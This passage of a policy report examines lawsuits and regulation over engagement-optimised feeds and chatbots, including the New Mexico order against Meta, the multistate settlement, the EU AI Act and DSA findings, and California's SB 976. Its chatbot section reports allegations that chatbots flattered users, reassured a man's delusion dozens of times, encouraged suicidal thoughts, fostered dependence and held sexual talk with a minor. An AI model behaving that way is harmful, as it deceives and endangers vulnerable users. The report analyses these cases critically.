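| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, apart from messages from connected users and urgent alerts |
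| "Like" counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together |
| Contact with adults | No recommending teenagers' accounts to adults they aren't connected with |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No change |
| Algorithms that rank content | No change |

The last two rows are surprising because the judge had found that those features do harm. He wrote that recommendation algorithms can create harmful feedback loops, and that the features together make it very difficult for many adolescents to stop scrolling. He gave several reasons for leaving them alone. The state's requests about the algorithm were too vague to enforce and would have amounted to putting Meta's business under someone else's management. Changing how posts appear would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, the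 federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Because only Meta was before the court, its rivals could also have kept the features and taken its users.

The state proposed alternatives through Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for it. He said Meta could ask users more often what they value, rely less on signals from impulsive behavior, and measure value over long periods instead of in the very short experiments he found it usually ran. A court could enforce a version of this with a numerical target, such as a required fall in the share of teenagers who tell an independent survey that they can't stop. That would address the complaint about vagueness, but not the one about free speech.

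The time limit is a remedy that leaves the ranking unchanged. Ninety hours a month averages three hours a day, so most teenagers would never reach the limit. It would cut off those who did, which should help some compulsive users. But a teenager could still spend ten hours a day on the app for nine days, and throughout those 90 hours the system would keep learning what holds her attention.

On causation, the judge relied mainly on experts who had reviewed the cohort evidence and on one who estimated that 21% of the state's troubled 11- to 17-year-olds would have been well without social media. Meta's experts replied that the research doesn't definitively establish cause. The judge found their analysis too restrictive and also noted that none of them regularly treats patients. That is an odd reason to discount them, because clinicians mostly see people who are already ill and can't easily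 tell how those patients would have fared without Instagram. The legal question was also easier than the scientific one, because Meta only had to be a substantial contributor, alongside other causes.

Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026) reports experts' complaints that the court order does not address some of the most harmful features. It also notes that the order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes. Tech Policy Press expects the order to change the incentives of Meta's managers if other places copy it. Meta said it would appeal. In Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, says he expects the appeal to take months or years.

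### The states' settlement

In October 2023, 42 attorneys general took legal action against Meta. According to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023), their central allegation was that the company had knowingly exploited weaknesses in young people's developing brains to make them use its apps habitually. The allegation nearly matches this report's definition of exploitation, but adds intent.

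Meta agreed to settle on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial involving four of the states, before any court had decided whether the allegation was true. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) puts the settlement at up to $17 billion over ten years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 48 states are part of the agreement. The exceptions are New Mexico, which had already had its own trial, and Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms too weak. The deal still needed court approval when the California Attorney General's Office announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

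Meta denied the allegations, so the settlement isn't an admission. Companies settle to avoid the risk of losing and the cost of more trials. According to PPC Land, the claims of injured individuals and school districts remain open despite the settlement. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that over 1,300 school districts have sued social media companies.

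Its terms go further than the New Mexico order by letting young users choose a feed that isn't personalised. Young users will also have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will have wide access to information. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, the daily limit will fall to one hour. That clause addresses the judge's concern about rivals, which a court could not do in a case with one defendant.

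The optional feed will help least where self-control is the problem. A teenager who wants to cut down may switch to it, just as many adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits on themselves, but can presumably switch back if the feed seems duller. Still, if the auditor can compare people's use before and after the change, the settlement could produce better evidence about personalised ranking than any of the trials did.

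### Deaths and delusions after chatbot use

Lawsuits over chatbots are newer, and nearly everything known about them comes from the plaintiffs' allegations. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that played a fictional character, talked to him sexually and, in their last exchange, urged him to come to it. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

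The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, says ChatGPT convinced him over three weeks that he had made a world-changing discovery in mathematics. The *New York Times* studied his transcript and reported that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that the chatbot had reassured him each time. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was not a ChatGPT user, alleged that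 the chatbot had strengthened her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself.

A user's suicide is not in itself evidence against a chatbot. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so there would be roughly 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million users even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. These cases are informative because of their transcripts, which show that a chatbot can agree with a delusion for weeks. Most audits use conversations too short to show this. But plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and even a full transcript doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

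The link to engagement objectives is even weaker. Several complaints allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety in GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to that model because it flattered users. To prove the allegation, the plaintiffs would need to show that a reward based on users' behaviour produced the replies in question. Similar replies can also come from training text, a character description or a written policy. Hay and colleagues mention a Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. If a chatbot did so under that policy, people had permitted the behaviour, and a learning algorithm did not have to discover it. The New Mexico order forbids such conversations with anyone under 18.

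### How law defines the wrong

American courts have had to fit these harms into old categories such as negligence and nuisance. In the European Union, two parts of Article 5 of the AI Act address exploitation directly. The article has applied since February 2025.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they wouldn't otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that materially distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, provided the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it.

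The words "or effect" matter most for learned systems, because they remove the need to prove that a company meant to distort anyone's behaviour. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission also recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques by itself, for example by gaming human feedback. Its examples of banned systems include a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play.

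Still, each condition excludes some cases. A feed that makes its users lose half an hour of sleep may not cause significant harm. A lonely adult with no disability and an ordinary income may have none of the vulnerabilities listed in part (b). Someone would also have to show that the system changed a decision, and averages and viewing logs don't establish that.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose, including to minors and to mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can therefore act without identifying an injured person. On 6 February 2026, it provisionally found that TikTok had broken this duty. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It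 suggested that TikTok might have to change the recommender as well as the interface. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission announced findings against Meta on 10 July.

When announced, both sets of findings were preliminary accusations that the companies could answer, and neither had led to a fine, which can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. But the TikTok case directly concerns the recommendation system, which the New Mexico judge left alone.

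California's SB 976, passed in 2024, forbids platforms from providing minors with an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. With some exceptions, the law defines this as a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device. The definition is easy to check, but it depends on the data used for ranking, not on what the ranking maximises. The law might therefore cover a personalised feed trained to minimise users' regret, but could miss one that shows everyone the videos with the highest average watch time.

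In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked its rule on hiding like counts. The New Mexico judge later considered hiding like counts safe because it barely affects content. The appeals court also held that a trade association couldn't challenge the feed rules on behalf of particular companies. Meta therefore filed its own suit in November 2025 (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025), and the dispute was still before the courts in August 2026.

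China has regulated AI companionship through rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. In a draft published in December 2025, regulators told providers not to make dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to let them leave when they ask to. The last requirement would cover the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. However, the ban on making dependence a design goal would be hard to apply to a chatbot that had learned to create dependence because it was rewarded for long conversations.

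### Other causes of distress

Meta's answer to the Los Angeles verdict was that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be linked to a single app. In New Mexico, it pointed to poverty, violence and family troubles, and to the fact that American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. (In a 2024 survey, 73% used YouTube daily, 57% TikTok and 50% Instagram.)

The judge accepted the facts but rejected the conclusion. Under an old rule of injury law, a defendant who injures someone with a thin skull must pay for the whole injury, and the same applies when the victim is a teenager whom abuse or poverty has made fragile. The rule is a sound reason to hold a company responsible for harm it has caused, but it doesn't help establish that the company caused the harm, because the same abuse or poverty could have led to both the illness and the hours on Instagram.

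### Design or content

Critics of these lawsuits also argue that the distinction between design and content is artificial. They say an infinite scroll of dull videos wouldn't keep anyone awake, so a plaintiff who blames the scroll is blaming the videos, and Section 230 makes the platform immune from liability for those. The New Mexico Department of Justice replied that it had deliberately sued Meta over how the company designed and maintained its own products, not as a publisher.

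The critics are right that the scroll does little alone, but the order of the videos also matters, and ranking is separate from both the videos and the interface. In Meta's 2020 experiment, users who got a chronological feed spent less time on its platforms, although the same people could still post there. A plaintiff could therefore object to a system that picks videos for a particular child according to what she can't resist, without objecting to any video on the site.

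American law has not settled whether platforms can be held liable for what they recommend. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after the app promoted a dangerous challenge to her. A federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so it was not covered by Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for content posted by others. That reasoning may give companies a different defence, because the First Amendment protects their expression.

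### Free speech

Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objects on those grounds to letting judges use nuisance law to force design changes on services built around speech. The danger he identifies extends beyond social media. If a court can order a platform to show less of whatever makes teenagers anxious, a future attorney general could seek limits on news about war or advice about contraception by claiming that it makes them anxious. The New Mexico judge took a similar view of remedies, though not of liability. According to Source NM, Torrez considers Section 230, a 1996 law, antiquated, but changing it wouldn't remove a First Amendment objection.

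Some remedies avoid most of the danger because they don't depend on what a post says. One rule could turn notifications off at night, and another could bar feeds from counting watch time after midnight as a success. The second would still change which posts people see, so platforms would challenge it.

The US Supreme Court has not ruled out such a rule. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards, as a newspaper editor does. It expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior, giving them what they appear to want. A pure engagement objective would produce such a feed. But platforms also apply their own content standards, so a court would first have to decide whether any real feed responds only to behavior.
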